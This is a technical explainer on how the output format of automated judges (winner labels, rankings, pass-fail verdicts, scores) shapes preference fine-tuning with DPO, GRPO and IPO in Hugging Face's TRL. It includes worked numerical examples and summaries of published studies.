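# How the Output Format of Automated Judges Shapes Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

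## Three judge outputs and how each becomes a training signal

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text, and it now learns from evaluations that say whether one answer is better than another or whether an answer is acceptable. At first, people supplied most of these evaluations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) dates the approach to around 2022, when developers trained a scoring model on pairs of answers that human labelers had compared, then used its scores to fine-tune the language model. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now often use another language model to compare answers.

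In a typical training step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A model or program called the judge evaluates them. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

The training algorithm uses only the judge's output, which is often a single digit, even if the judge read several pages of text. The output can be a winner label, which names only the best of two or more answers; a full ranking, which orders all the answers from best to worst; or a pass-fail verdict on a single answer. A graded score, such as 7 out of 10, contains more information than any of these if the judge can produce it reliably. Policies trained on different types of output can behave differently, even when the outputs come from the same judge with the same opinions.

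### The judge classes in TRL

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for preference-based fine-tuning, has a separate judge class for each output format, which makes it convenient for defining the formats.

A pairwise judge takes a prompt and two answers and returns the index of the better answer, counting from zero. Hugging Face's documentation page *Judges* gives an example with two prompts. One is about the capital of France, with the answers "Paris" and "Lyon", and the other is about the biggest planet, with the answers "Saturn" and "Jupiter". The judge returns 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, choosing "Paris" and "Jupiter". The example uses a ready-made judge that sends both answers to a language model, Llama 3 70B Instruct by default, and limits its reply to one token, so the model can't write out any reasoning before it chooses.

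A rank judge takes a prompt with any number of answers and returns a list that ranks them. TRL provides a base class for it, but the only finished rank judge on the documentation page returns a random order for testing, so users who want real rankings have to write their own.

The binary judge, which came later, takes one answer and returns 1 if it satisfies a constraint and 0 if it does not, according to Hugging Face's page for version 1.0. The constraint can be, for example, "is factually correct" or "contains no insults", and the developer may supply a reference answer for comparison.

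Pairwise and binary judges also return −1 when a call fails, such as when the underlying model returns an invalid answer. Hugging Face leaves the calling program to handle these failures. PairRM, a small model built for comparing answers, can return the probability that the first answer is better instead of a plain index. This distinguishes a close call at 0.55 from a clear win at 0.99, which would both have the same index.

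### From a choice to a gradient

An optimizer needs a quantity to increase or decrease, and "the second one" is not a quantity. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score s, and that the chance of answer a beating answer b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ( s(a) − s(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a seven-point lead gives 99.9%.

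The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both doesn't change any probability, so no number of winner labels can show whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible. The size of the difference is also hard to recover. If the judge is noisy in the way the model assumes, the size can be estimated from how often the weaker answer wins over many comparisons. But a judge that always picks the better answer produces the same label for a narrow win as for a wide one.

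One way to use the model is to train a separate reward model R, a network that assigns a number to any answer. For each comparison with a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, training minimizes

−log σ( R(w) − R(l) )

which is small when R puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one. Liu and colleagues point out that this objective constrains relative rewards and requires no absolute scores. They pair the other kinds of label with other losses. For a verdict v of 1 or 0, the reward model outputs a probability r of passing, and training minimizes the cross-entropy −( v log r + (1 − v) log(1 − r) ). For a graded score, training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted score and the given one. Both of these losses do tie the reward model to an absolute level.

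Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the reward model. Its derivation begins with the goal that reward-based fine-tuning already had: earn a high reward r without drifting far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before the fine-tuning. A number β sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. For that goal the best possible policy has a known form,

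π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y for the given prompt, π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula:

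DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) )

Everything in this expression comes from the two language models and the label. The quantity inside σ is the margin, h. A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, both with weight β · σ(−h). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so h is zero and every pair has weight β / 2. As the policy comes to favor the chosen answer, h grows and the weight shrinks.

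TRL connects this loss to a judge in its online DPO trainer. The policy samples two answers and the judge picks one, which becomes w, while the other becomes l. Training on this pair changes the policy slightly, and the policy then samples again. According to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the trainer accepts either a pairwise judge or a reward function that returns numbers, but not both. It does not accept a rank judge or a binary judge.

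### From rewards to advantages

Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, takes a different input. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and it needs one number per answer, the reward. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, the judge's outputs become rewards, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer i:

A(i) = ( r(i) − m ) / s

Here r(i) is the reward of answer i, m is the mean reward of the group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm then moves the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. A positive advantage reinforces the answer and a negative one discourages it. (The full method also limits how far a single step can go and usually penalizes drift from a reference model, but the judge's output enters through the advantage.)

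The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so GRPO cannot reinforce every answer, even if all of them are good. Rescaling the rewards does not change the advantages, so rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have the same effect as 30, 20, 10 and 0.

Verdicts are the easiest to use as a training signal because 1 and 0 are already numbers. Either a model or a program can produce them. In one example in Hugging Face's *Releases*, the reward function for arithmetic problems returns 1.0 if the correct number appears in the policy's answer and 0.0 if it doesn't. A ranking contains no numbers, so the developer has to assign them, and evenly spaced ones are the obvious choice. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, avoids this choice by working with the probability of the order itself. A winner label becomes a 1 for the winner and a 0 for every other response.

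### Four answers, judged four ways

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A, B, C and D, whose true quality on a ten-point scale is 9, 8, 3 and 2. Neither the policy nor the training algorithm has access to these numbers. The judge evaluates the answers without error, and the pass mark is 5.

With a winner label, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so A gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic gives the table's values for the other outputs, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the ranking.

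| Answer | Hidden quality | Winner label, best of four | Full ranking, evenly spaced | Pass-fail verdicts | The scores themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | +1.73 | +1.34 | +1 | +1.15 |
| B | 8 | −0.58 | +0.45 | +1 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D | 2 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −1 | −1.15 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three instead shrinks every advantage by the same 13% and changes nothing else.)

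Answer B's training signal varies greatly from column to column. B is nearly as good as A, yet under the winner label GRPO discourages it as strongly as D, the worst of the four. The ranking gives B a better signal but puts the same 0.89 between each pair of neighbors, even though one point of quality separates A from B and five points separate B from C. Verdicts distort the distances in the opposite way, with no gap between A and B or between C and D, and a wide gap between B and C.

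In this example that happens to be about right. If we take the last column as the ideal, the verdict advantages correlate with it at 0.99, the ranking advantages at 0.96 and the winner-label advantages at 0.66. But the verdicts do this well because the pass mark falls in the large gap between 8 and 3. With a mark of 8.5, only A passes, so the verdicts become 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages match those of the winner label, and the correlation falls to 0.66. A mark of 2.5, which fails only D, also gives 0.66. The ranking doesn't use a pass mark, so these changes don't affect it.

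DPO would train on the same four answers in pairs. With A and B, it pushes the answer of quality 9 up and the answer of quality 8 down. With C and D, it pushes up an answer of quality 3. In the first step, both pairs have the same weight, β / 2, and so does the pair of A and D, even though those two answers differ much more in quality.

### When all four pass, or all four fail

If the policy improves until its four answers have qualities 9, 8, 7 and 6, all of them pass and each gets a reward of 1. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The group contributes nothing to the policy update, although A is still clearly better than D.

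The ranking has not changed, so its advantages are still +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training continues to separate good answers from slightly better ones, which is useful if the aim is the best possible answer. But GRPO also discourages an answer of quality 6 as strongly as it discouraged the answer of quality 2, and would do so even if the four qualities were 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6. With differences that small, a real judge would probably be ranking on noise or taste.

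Exact graded scores have the same problem. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 give the same advantages as the ranking because they are evenly spaced and dividing by s removes their scale. A version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by s would keep the scale.

When all four answers fail, with qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the verdicts are again identical and produce no signal. The ranking still gives the answer of quality 4 +1.34. Whether this helps depends on the task. An essay of quality 4 may be a useful step toward one of quality 6, and a policy that never passes has no other way to start learning. For an arithmetic problem with one correct result, the top-ranked wrong answer may only be the most plausible one, and reinforcing it teaches the policy to produce persuasive wrong answers.

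Uniform groups are common enough in practice that TRL's developers have added a way to handle them. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 0.24.0 introduced an experimental replay buffer that replaces groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation with other samples. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of the library's first stable major version, describes warnings planned for the training loop. One sample warning, "Advantage signal has collapsed," covers a group with almost no spread in its rewards.

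### How much an output can convey

The number of possible outputs limits how much information each format can carry. The maximum, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that number. A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. A choice of one winner among four has four outcomes, or 2 bits. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, or about 4.58 bits. Four binary verdicts have 16 possible combinations, or 4 bits.

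The maximum information each format can convey grows at a different rate with the number of answers. For sixteen answers, the winner label conveys at most 4 bits, the verdicts 16 and the ranking about 44. The verdicts have the highest limit for two or three answers, and the ranking does for four or more.

An output conveys the most information only when all its possible values are equally likely, which for verdicts means that the policy passes half the time. If the policy passes 90% of the time and the four results are independent, the verdicts convey about 1.9 bits in total. At 99%, they convey about 0.3 bits. The ranking doesn't necessarily convey less as the policy improves, although the information may not be useful when the four answers are nearly equal.

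The three outputs also carry different kinds of information. In the example with qualities 9, 8, 3 and 2, the four answers form six pairs. The ranking gives the order of all six, and the winner label gives the order of the three that include A. The verdicts give the order of four, since A and B each beat C and D, but not of A and B or of C and D. However, the verdicts also show that B is good enough and C is not, which a ranking can't show at any group size.

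### How a bare index can mislead

Because these outputs are so compact, a 0 in the wrong convention looks exactly like a 0 in the right one. TRL's documentation has an example of this.

Hugging Face gives an example class called PrefersShorterJudge to show how to define a custom judge. For each pair of answers, the code returns 0 if the first is longer than the second, and 1 otherwise. But 0 means the first answer won, so whenever the lengths differ, the code returns the index of the longer answer, when it is supposed to prefer the shorter one.

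The error is easy to check by hand with the page's example. The first pair is "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." The second is "Jupiter is the biggest planet in the solar system." and "Jupiter". The expected output, shown beside the call, is 0, 1, which picks the short answer in each pair, but the printed code returns 1, 0, which picks the long ones. Replacing the greater-than sign with a less-than sign fixes it. The same lines remain in the version 1.0 edition of the page.

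This error is trivial in documentation, but in a training run it would swap the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, and DPO would train the policy to pad its answers. No error message would appear, since both numbers are valid outputs. The loss would also fall normally, because the policy would be fitting the labels it was given.

The value −1 can cause errors that are harder to notice. In Python, the language TRL is written in, index −1 refers to the last item of a list. If a program uses the judge's output to look up the winning answer without first checking for failed calls, it will take the second answer of the pair as the winner each time the judge fails. With a binary judge, a different problem arises if the program uses the outputs directly as rewards. Suppose A passes, the call for B fails, and C and D do not pass. The rewards are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.41,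 −1.41, 0 and 0. GRPO then discourages B, an answer of quality 8, but not the two bad answers.

Judges often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt (position bias), so TRL's judge methods have an option to shuffle the answers before the judge reads them. The returned index then refers to the shuffled order. A custom judge that shuffles must convert it back to the original order, or the index may point to the wrong answer.

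A ranking written as a list of numbers is ambiguous. It can list the answers from best to worst, or it can give the rank of each answer in turn. The documentation for the rank judge describes the output as the ranks of each completion, which suggests the second reading. In the version 1.0 edition, however, Hugging Face uses the first reading, explaining that the list 1, 2, 0 means the second answer is best, followed by the third and then the first. If the numbers were ranks, the third answer would be best and the second worst.

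The page's other example does not show which reading is correct, because its lists, [0, 1, 2] and [1, 0], mean the same thing under both. The same is true of 4 of the 6 possible orders of three answers and 10 of the 24 orders of four, so a developer who tests the code on a few short lists may well see nothing wrong. But if the four answers from the table reach the judge in the order D, A, B, C, a correct best-to-worst list is [1, 2, 3, 0]. A program that reads it as a list of ranks will put C first, D second, A third and B last. C, with a quality of 3, then receives +1.34, and B, with a quality of 8, receives −1.34.

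### Why TRL set its judges aside

TRL had pairwise and rank judges before it had a binary judge. A contributor who signs as gaetanlop proposed the binary judge along with a class for combining several binary judges. Hugging Face announced the combining class with version 0.13.

All of them are now in TRL's experimental module. Hugging Face dates the move to version 1.0 in that version's judges page, but the release notes list it under version 0.26.0, and the online DPO page already imported its judge from the experimental module when 0.27.0 was the latest stable release. The two dates are compatible because, according to Hugging Face, the maintainers deliberately spread the breaking changes needed for version 1.0 across the releases before it. Version 1.0, published on 31 March 2026, was the first release with an explicit promise of stability for the rest of the library.

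Code in the experimental module has no such promise and may change or disappear in any release without notice. Hugging Face's *Experimental* advises against relying on it in production.

In their version 1.0 post, the maintainers criticize the design of the judges, though they do not discuss the move itself. They had introduced a common Judge abstraction early on to unify the ways of evaluating a model's outputs, but they write that "it was never really used". It did not match how people evaluated outputs, and it added a layer of code without adding value. They now think they should have shipped the individual judges without the unifying class, and they describe what remains as mostly legacy.

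This is an assessment of a software design, and the three formats do not depend on it. The DPO and GRPO trainers are both in TRL's stable core. DPO still needs a record of which of two answers won, and GRPO still needs a number for each answer. The judge classes still work with the experimental online DPO trainer, which accepts a pairwise judge directly. The stable DPO trainer instead expects a ready-made preference dataset, and the GRPO trainer gets its numbers from reward functions, so a developer who wants to use a judge with either must first convert its output into pairs or rewards.

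## Training directly on the better of two answers

The most direct use of a winner label is to train on it immediately, as online DPO does. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this procedure in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Until then, DPO had mostly used a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by another model and labeled by people before training began. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones in the set, and the set has no labels for the mistakes the policy makes now.

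### One training step

Guo and colleagues trained an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used the large version as the judge. In each training step, the extra-small model samples two answers to a prompt, with enough randomness that they usually differ. The researchers give the judge the prompt, both answers and a description of a good answer, and tell it to reply "1" or "2". They record the probability the judge assigns to each of those two tokens, then repeat the process with the answers swapped and average each answer's two probabilities to cancel position bias.

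Suppose the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, so training treats the first answer as chosen (w) and the second as rejected (l), without using the 0.6 itself.

The policy's weights affect the DPO loss both directly and by determining which answers the policy samples. The gradient omits the second effect and treats the two answers and the label as fixed data, so the update takes no more compute than in ordinary DPO.

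On a task of summarizing forum posts, human raters preferred the online policy to one trained with offline DPO in 63.74% of comparisons and preferred the offline policy in 7.69%. The rest were ties. On a helpfulness task, the figures were 58.60% and 20.20%. The scoring model's ratings of the offline policy also fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while its ratings of the online policy kept rising.

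This comparison changes both the answers and the labels, because the offline policy learned from old answers labelled by humans and the online policy from fresh answers labelled by a model. A further experiment by Guo and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. When they replaced the large judge with one the size of the policy, the online policy's win rate against offline DPO fell from 82.12% to 35.8%, as evaluated by Gemini Pro. Human raters saw a smaller gap, giving the online policy an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5 and the offline policy 3.46. On both measures, fresh answers labelled by the weak judge were no improvement on old answers labelled by humans.

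*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* raises a more general doubt about gains from AI feedback. It argues that the gains in popular open-source recipes arise almost entirely because the earlier supervised stage used a weak teacher, so the feedback stage mostly makes up for poor supervised training.

Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the method needs many of them. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behavior change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. Together, the comparisons move the policy toward whatever the judge is told to favor. When they told the judge to favor helpful and very short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, but remained slightly above the policy's rating of 3.19 before this training.

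### Only the gap between the two answers

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−h) · ( ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) )

where h is the margin, as before. The loss depends on the policy only through h. If the log-probabilities of both answers rise or fall by the same amount, h doesn't change and neither does the loss.

With β at 0.1, if training raises the log-probability of w by 5 and lowers that of l by 5, the margin is 1. If training lowers the log-probability of w by 5 and that of l by 15, the margin is also 1, so the two outcomes have the same DPO loss. In the second case, however, the policy has become about 150 times less likely to write the answer that the judge chose. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO, a variant discussed below, both control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but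 do not keep each probability close to its starting value.

The lost probability has to go to other answers, which the judge may never have evaluated. Online training has some protection that offline training lacks, since an answer that becomes common will soon turn up in a sampled pair.

The gradient does not depend directly on the quality of the answers. Narrow and decisive wins start with the same weight, and later have equal weights whenever their margins are equal. A decisive win can end up with a larger margin than a narrow one only if something other than the single label distinguishes them, and the usual candidate is the judge's mistakes.

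### A judge that errs at a known rate

Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability p, and that the policy sees many labels for the same pair or for very similar ones. The average loss is then

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

The derivative of the loss with respect to h is σ(h) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(h) = p, or h = log( p / (1 − p) ). This margin is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, for a judge that errs 30% of the time, and 2.20 for one that errs 10% of the time.

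DPO's target margin for a pair of answers depends on how reliably the judge picks the winner. If the judge errs at the same rate on every pair, every pair has the same target margin, whether the answers differ by one point of quality or by seven. Target margins reflect differences in quality only if the judge errs more often on close pairs, in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Random errors at a constant rate in such a judge's labels shrink large target margins by a greater proportion than small ones. Suppose the judge would favor the better answer in a pair 99% of the time, and 10% of its labels are flipped at random. The better answer then wins 89.2% of the time, and the target margin falls from 4.60 to 2.11, a drop of more than half. For a pair where the judge would favor the better answer 60% of the time, the same flips lower the target margin from 0.41 to 0.32, a drop of about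 a fifth.

If the error rate ε is known, the loss can correct for it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes one such method, robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024. With L(h) for the ordinary loss −log σ(h), the corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) L(h) − ε L(−h) ) / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over labels that flip at rate ε, equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. The correction makes individual updates noisier because it divides by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 at an error rate of 30% and zero at 50%.

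The large PaLM 2 judge agreed with human labels 73.23% of the time on summaries and slightly under 70% on the other two tasks. A real judge's error rate of about 30% differs from random noise, though, because a language model that picks its most probable token gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair. Asking again therefore doesn't average the errors away.

### Labels without noise

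Perfectly consistent labels cause a different problem. With p = 1, the average loss is −log σ(h), which keeps falling as h grows and has no minimum. The weight σ(−h) shrinks but never reaches zero, so every update increases the margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always beats another, the optimal policy gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. β is supposed to hold the policy near the reference model, but it does so less as the labels become more consistent.

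This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of raters would prefer the first answer, three labels will all favor it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous.

Training a separate reward model reduces the problem, though not by design. The ideal rewards for unanimous labels are also infinite, but in practice reward models underfit and give finite ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this restraint.

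Their remedy is identity preference optimization, or IPO. Reward-based training and DPO both, in effect, maximize the log-odds of winning, log( p / (1 − p) ), which has no upper limit. IPO maximizes the probability of winning itself, with the same penalty for drift. A probability can't exceed 1, so the pull on the policy is bounded. By the same route as for DPO, the researchers turn this objective into a loss on pairs, which in terms of the margin h is

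IPO loss = ( h − ½ )² / β²

The loss is smallest at h = ½, and gradient descent lowers h if it rises above that value. If the judge errs at rate ε, the minimum moves to h = ½ (1 − 2ε).

| Judge's error rate | Margin that minimizes the DPO loss | Margin that minimizes the IPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0% | no limit | 0.50 |

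Even small margins correspond to large changes in the policy, because its log-probabilities change by h / β. With β at 0.1, a DPO margin of 2.20 means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The IPO margin of 0.40 means a factor of about 55. Training normally stops long before DPO reaches such values, and stopping early is a common way to limit the damage.

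IPO does not distinguish narrow wins from decisive ones. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which strengthens the signal for pairs whose true difference is small and weakens it for pairs whose true difference is large.

Online sampling probably also helps with the runaway margin, because the policy rarely sees the same pair twice. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online IPO far outperformed offline IPO, but raters scored it no higher than online DPO (3.84 and 3.95, from separate comparisons). Researchers are still working on the problem for fixed datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them to favor answers on which they agree.

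### Keeping the judge's probability

The judge in online DPO computes a probability and then discards it. A soft label keeps it. If q is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, the loss for the pair is

−q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h)

This is the average loss from before, with the judge's stated probability q in place of the frequency p. The update has a weight of β( q − σ(h) ). At the start of training σ(h) is 0.5, so a pair with q = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.49β and a pair with q = 0.55 gets 0.05β, about a tenth as much. With ordinary winner labels, both would get 0.5β. The margins also stop growing once they reach 4.60 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second.

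All of this depends on q being calibrated. If an overconfident judge returns 0.999 for most pairs, its soft labels are nearly the same as hard labels.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much useful information these probabilities contain. They used four judges, GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts were of three kinds, which asked the judge to score one answer at a time, score two together, or name the better of two. For each, they compared the mode, the judge's most probable output, with the mean over all its possible outputs. Suppose a judge scoring on a nine-point scale gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Both answers have a mode of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6.

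The test data were 2,985 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred answers, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. Picking the correct winner counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Combining the judges, the prompts, the four RewardBench categories and whether the judge reasoned first gave 120 cases, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them. When the judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time without reasoning first, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

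Ties explain most of the difference. In that setting, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. On those pairs, the mean still ranked the better answer higher about 70% of the time.

When the judge only names a winner, the gain comes from averaging the two orders before choosing an answer rather than after. With two options and the two orders averaged, the mean and the mode always pick the same answer. In the earlier example of 0.9 and 0.3, a program that records each choice separately gets one vote for each answer and has to call a tie, while a program that averages first gets 0.6 and picks a winner. In a version of the test that also let the judge declare a tie, averaging first raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, even with the mode. Guo and colleagues already averaged first, so the study gives little reason to expect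 that soft labels would improve their choice of winners, only their measure of how sure the judge is.

Even that measure largely disappears if the judge reasons before it answers. When GPT-4o named the better answer on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its output was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Once the judge has written an argument for one answer, it almost always assigns that answer nearly all the probability. A developer could ask for several independent arguments and count how many favor each answer, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not try this. Dropping the reasoning can also lower accuracy. Llama named the better RewardBench answer 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without, using the mean in both cases.

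The study measured agreement with known preferences but did not train any policy on the results, which the paper lists as a limitation. These measurements therefore can't show whether soft labels produce better policies.

### Trade-offs that comparisons leave open

Soft labels try to recover some of the strength of a preference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) call a label ordinal if it records only which of two answers is better, and cardinal if it also records by how much. Their theorem states that no algorithm that uses only ordinal labels can always pick the model the developer would most prefer from those it could produce.

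The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. On a medical question, the first model gives the correct dose and the second gives a wrong one. On a request to polish a letter, the second model writes better. A developer who runs a health service prefers the first model, and a developer who runs an editing service prefers the second. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical datasets of winner labels. Any algorithm will therefore return the same model to both developers, and one of them will not get the model they prefer.

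This worst-case result doesn't show how often ordinal training picks badly, and it applies only when the policy can't improve on both prompts at once. Whitfill and Slocum therefore looked for trade-offs in an actual DPO run. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs, and although the average fell, 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary overfitting or mislabeled pairs, so the figure is only suggestive.

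Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons why DPO can't rely on the Bradley-Terry model to recover the strength of a preference from how often the weaker answer wins. Real datasets seldom contain more than one label per pair, so there is usually no frequency to observe. Frequency also measures how widely people agree rather than how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, but the medical choice matters more.

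The second reply also applies to soft labels. A judge can be 99% sure that one answer has a spelling mistake. That probability measures how clear the difference is, but solving the problem in the theorem requires knowing how much the difference matters.

### Putting a price on the better answer

To measure that, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to pick the better of two answers to a prompt and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The payments were hypothetical. Five labelers priced over 25,000 comparisons, with prompts and answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset released by Anthropic. They reported that pricing took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone.

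Cardinal DPO minimizes ( h − w )², where h is the margin of the better answer over the worse one and w now denotes the price rather than the chosen answer. This is IPO's loss with a separate target for each comparison instead of ½ for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that reward-based training on prices finds the preferred model, given unlimited data and prices that accurately reflect what the developer values.

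On held-out comparisons, the margins of a model trained on prices predicted the stated prices with 55.92% lower squared error than those of a model trained with DPO. Part of this advantage is expected, because only the model trained on prices was trained to reduce that error. Still, the gap would be hard to explain if the prices contained no pattern that a model could learn.

A small experiment directly tested the concern raised by the theorem. The researchers built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, cardinal DPO favored the preferred model 90.27% of the time and DPO 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO favored it 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%.

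They then fine-tuned a real chat model, Mistral-7B, on the priced comparisons.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate against GPT-4 | 3.80% | 5.9% |
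| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The pattern fits the theory. The priced model isn't right more often, but it does better on expensive comparisons and worse on matters of style. The evidence for it is thin, though. Both models favor the preferred answer only about half the time, and when the researchers raised β from 0.1 to 0.25, the rate fell to 34.0% for both. The Arena-Hard gain is proportionally large but only 2.1 points in absolute terms, and the table has no error bars.

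### What carries over to automated judges

All the prices came from human labelers, but the theorem also applies to automated judges because its proof doesn't depend on who supplies the labels. A perfect automated judge that returns only winner labels would leave the same trade-offs unresolved.

The evidence for prices is harder to transfer to language models. A model could state prices without having money to spend, since the human labelers didn't spend any either. But its prices would have to be consistent across prompts, so that a 5 on a medical question means five times as much as a 1 on a letter. Whitfill and Slocum did not ask a language model for prices, so we can't tell from their data whether its prices would be consistent.

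In one experiment, they treated a reward model as the true standard of quality and used it to label a large set of answer pairs. They then trained one policy with DPO on which answer won, and another on the difference in reward. The second policy reached a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 steps it had already passed the level DPO reached in more than 14,000. Because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, the experiment shows that discarding the size of the difference makes the policy worse if the judge's sizes are correct, but it doesn't test whether they are.

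*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the binary labels in online AI feedback as a bottleneck and proposes having the automated judge supply a reward instead. This proposal depends on whether the judge can supply a good reward, and there is a long-standing argument that it can't.

### The case for comparisons

Developers settled on comparisons because absolute scales are hard to use consistently. One labeler may give a 3 to an answer that another gives a 4, and the same labeler may grade more strictly after a run of good answers. Even when a labeler is consistent, the difference in quality between a 3 and a 4 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5. Choosing the better of two answers avoids these problems.

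Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had human annotators rate each of two answers on a five-point scale, then say which was better and whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. This gave them both ratings and preferences for the same answers, which earlier public datasets had not offered.

Some of their findings support comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the ratings did not capture some real differences. After the researchers filtered the data, annotators agreed more on preferences (0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on helpfulness ratings (0.791). However, much of the agreement on preferences came from the filtering. Agreement on the raw preferences was only 0.489, and one of the filters removed the 22% of pairs whose preferences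 averaged out to about zero.

The reward models trained on the two kinds of data scored nearly the same on RewardBench. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and a Bradley-Terry model trained only on which answer won scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better, raised the Bradley-Terry model's score to 92.7. Starting from the ratings model and then training on the weighted preferences gave 93.7, and a further adjustment brought it to 94.1.

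Ratings, in other words, did not turn out to be too inconsistent to train on, at least with careful annotators. The weakest of these signals was the bare winner label, and adding three steps of strength removed most of its disadvantage. (RewardBench only checks which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, so it is silent on the trade-offs between prompts that worry Whitfill and Slocum.)

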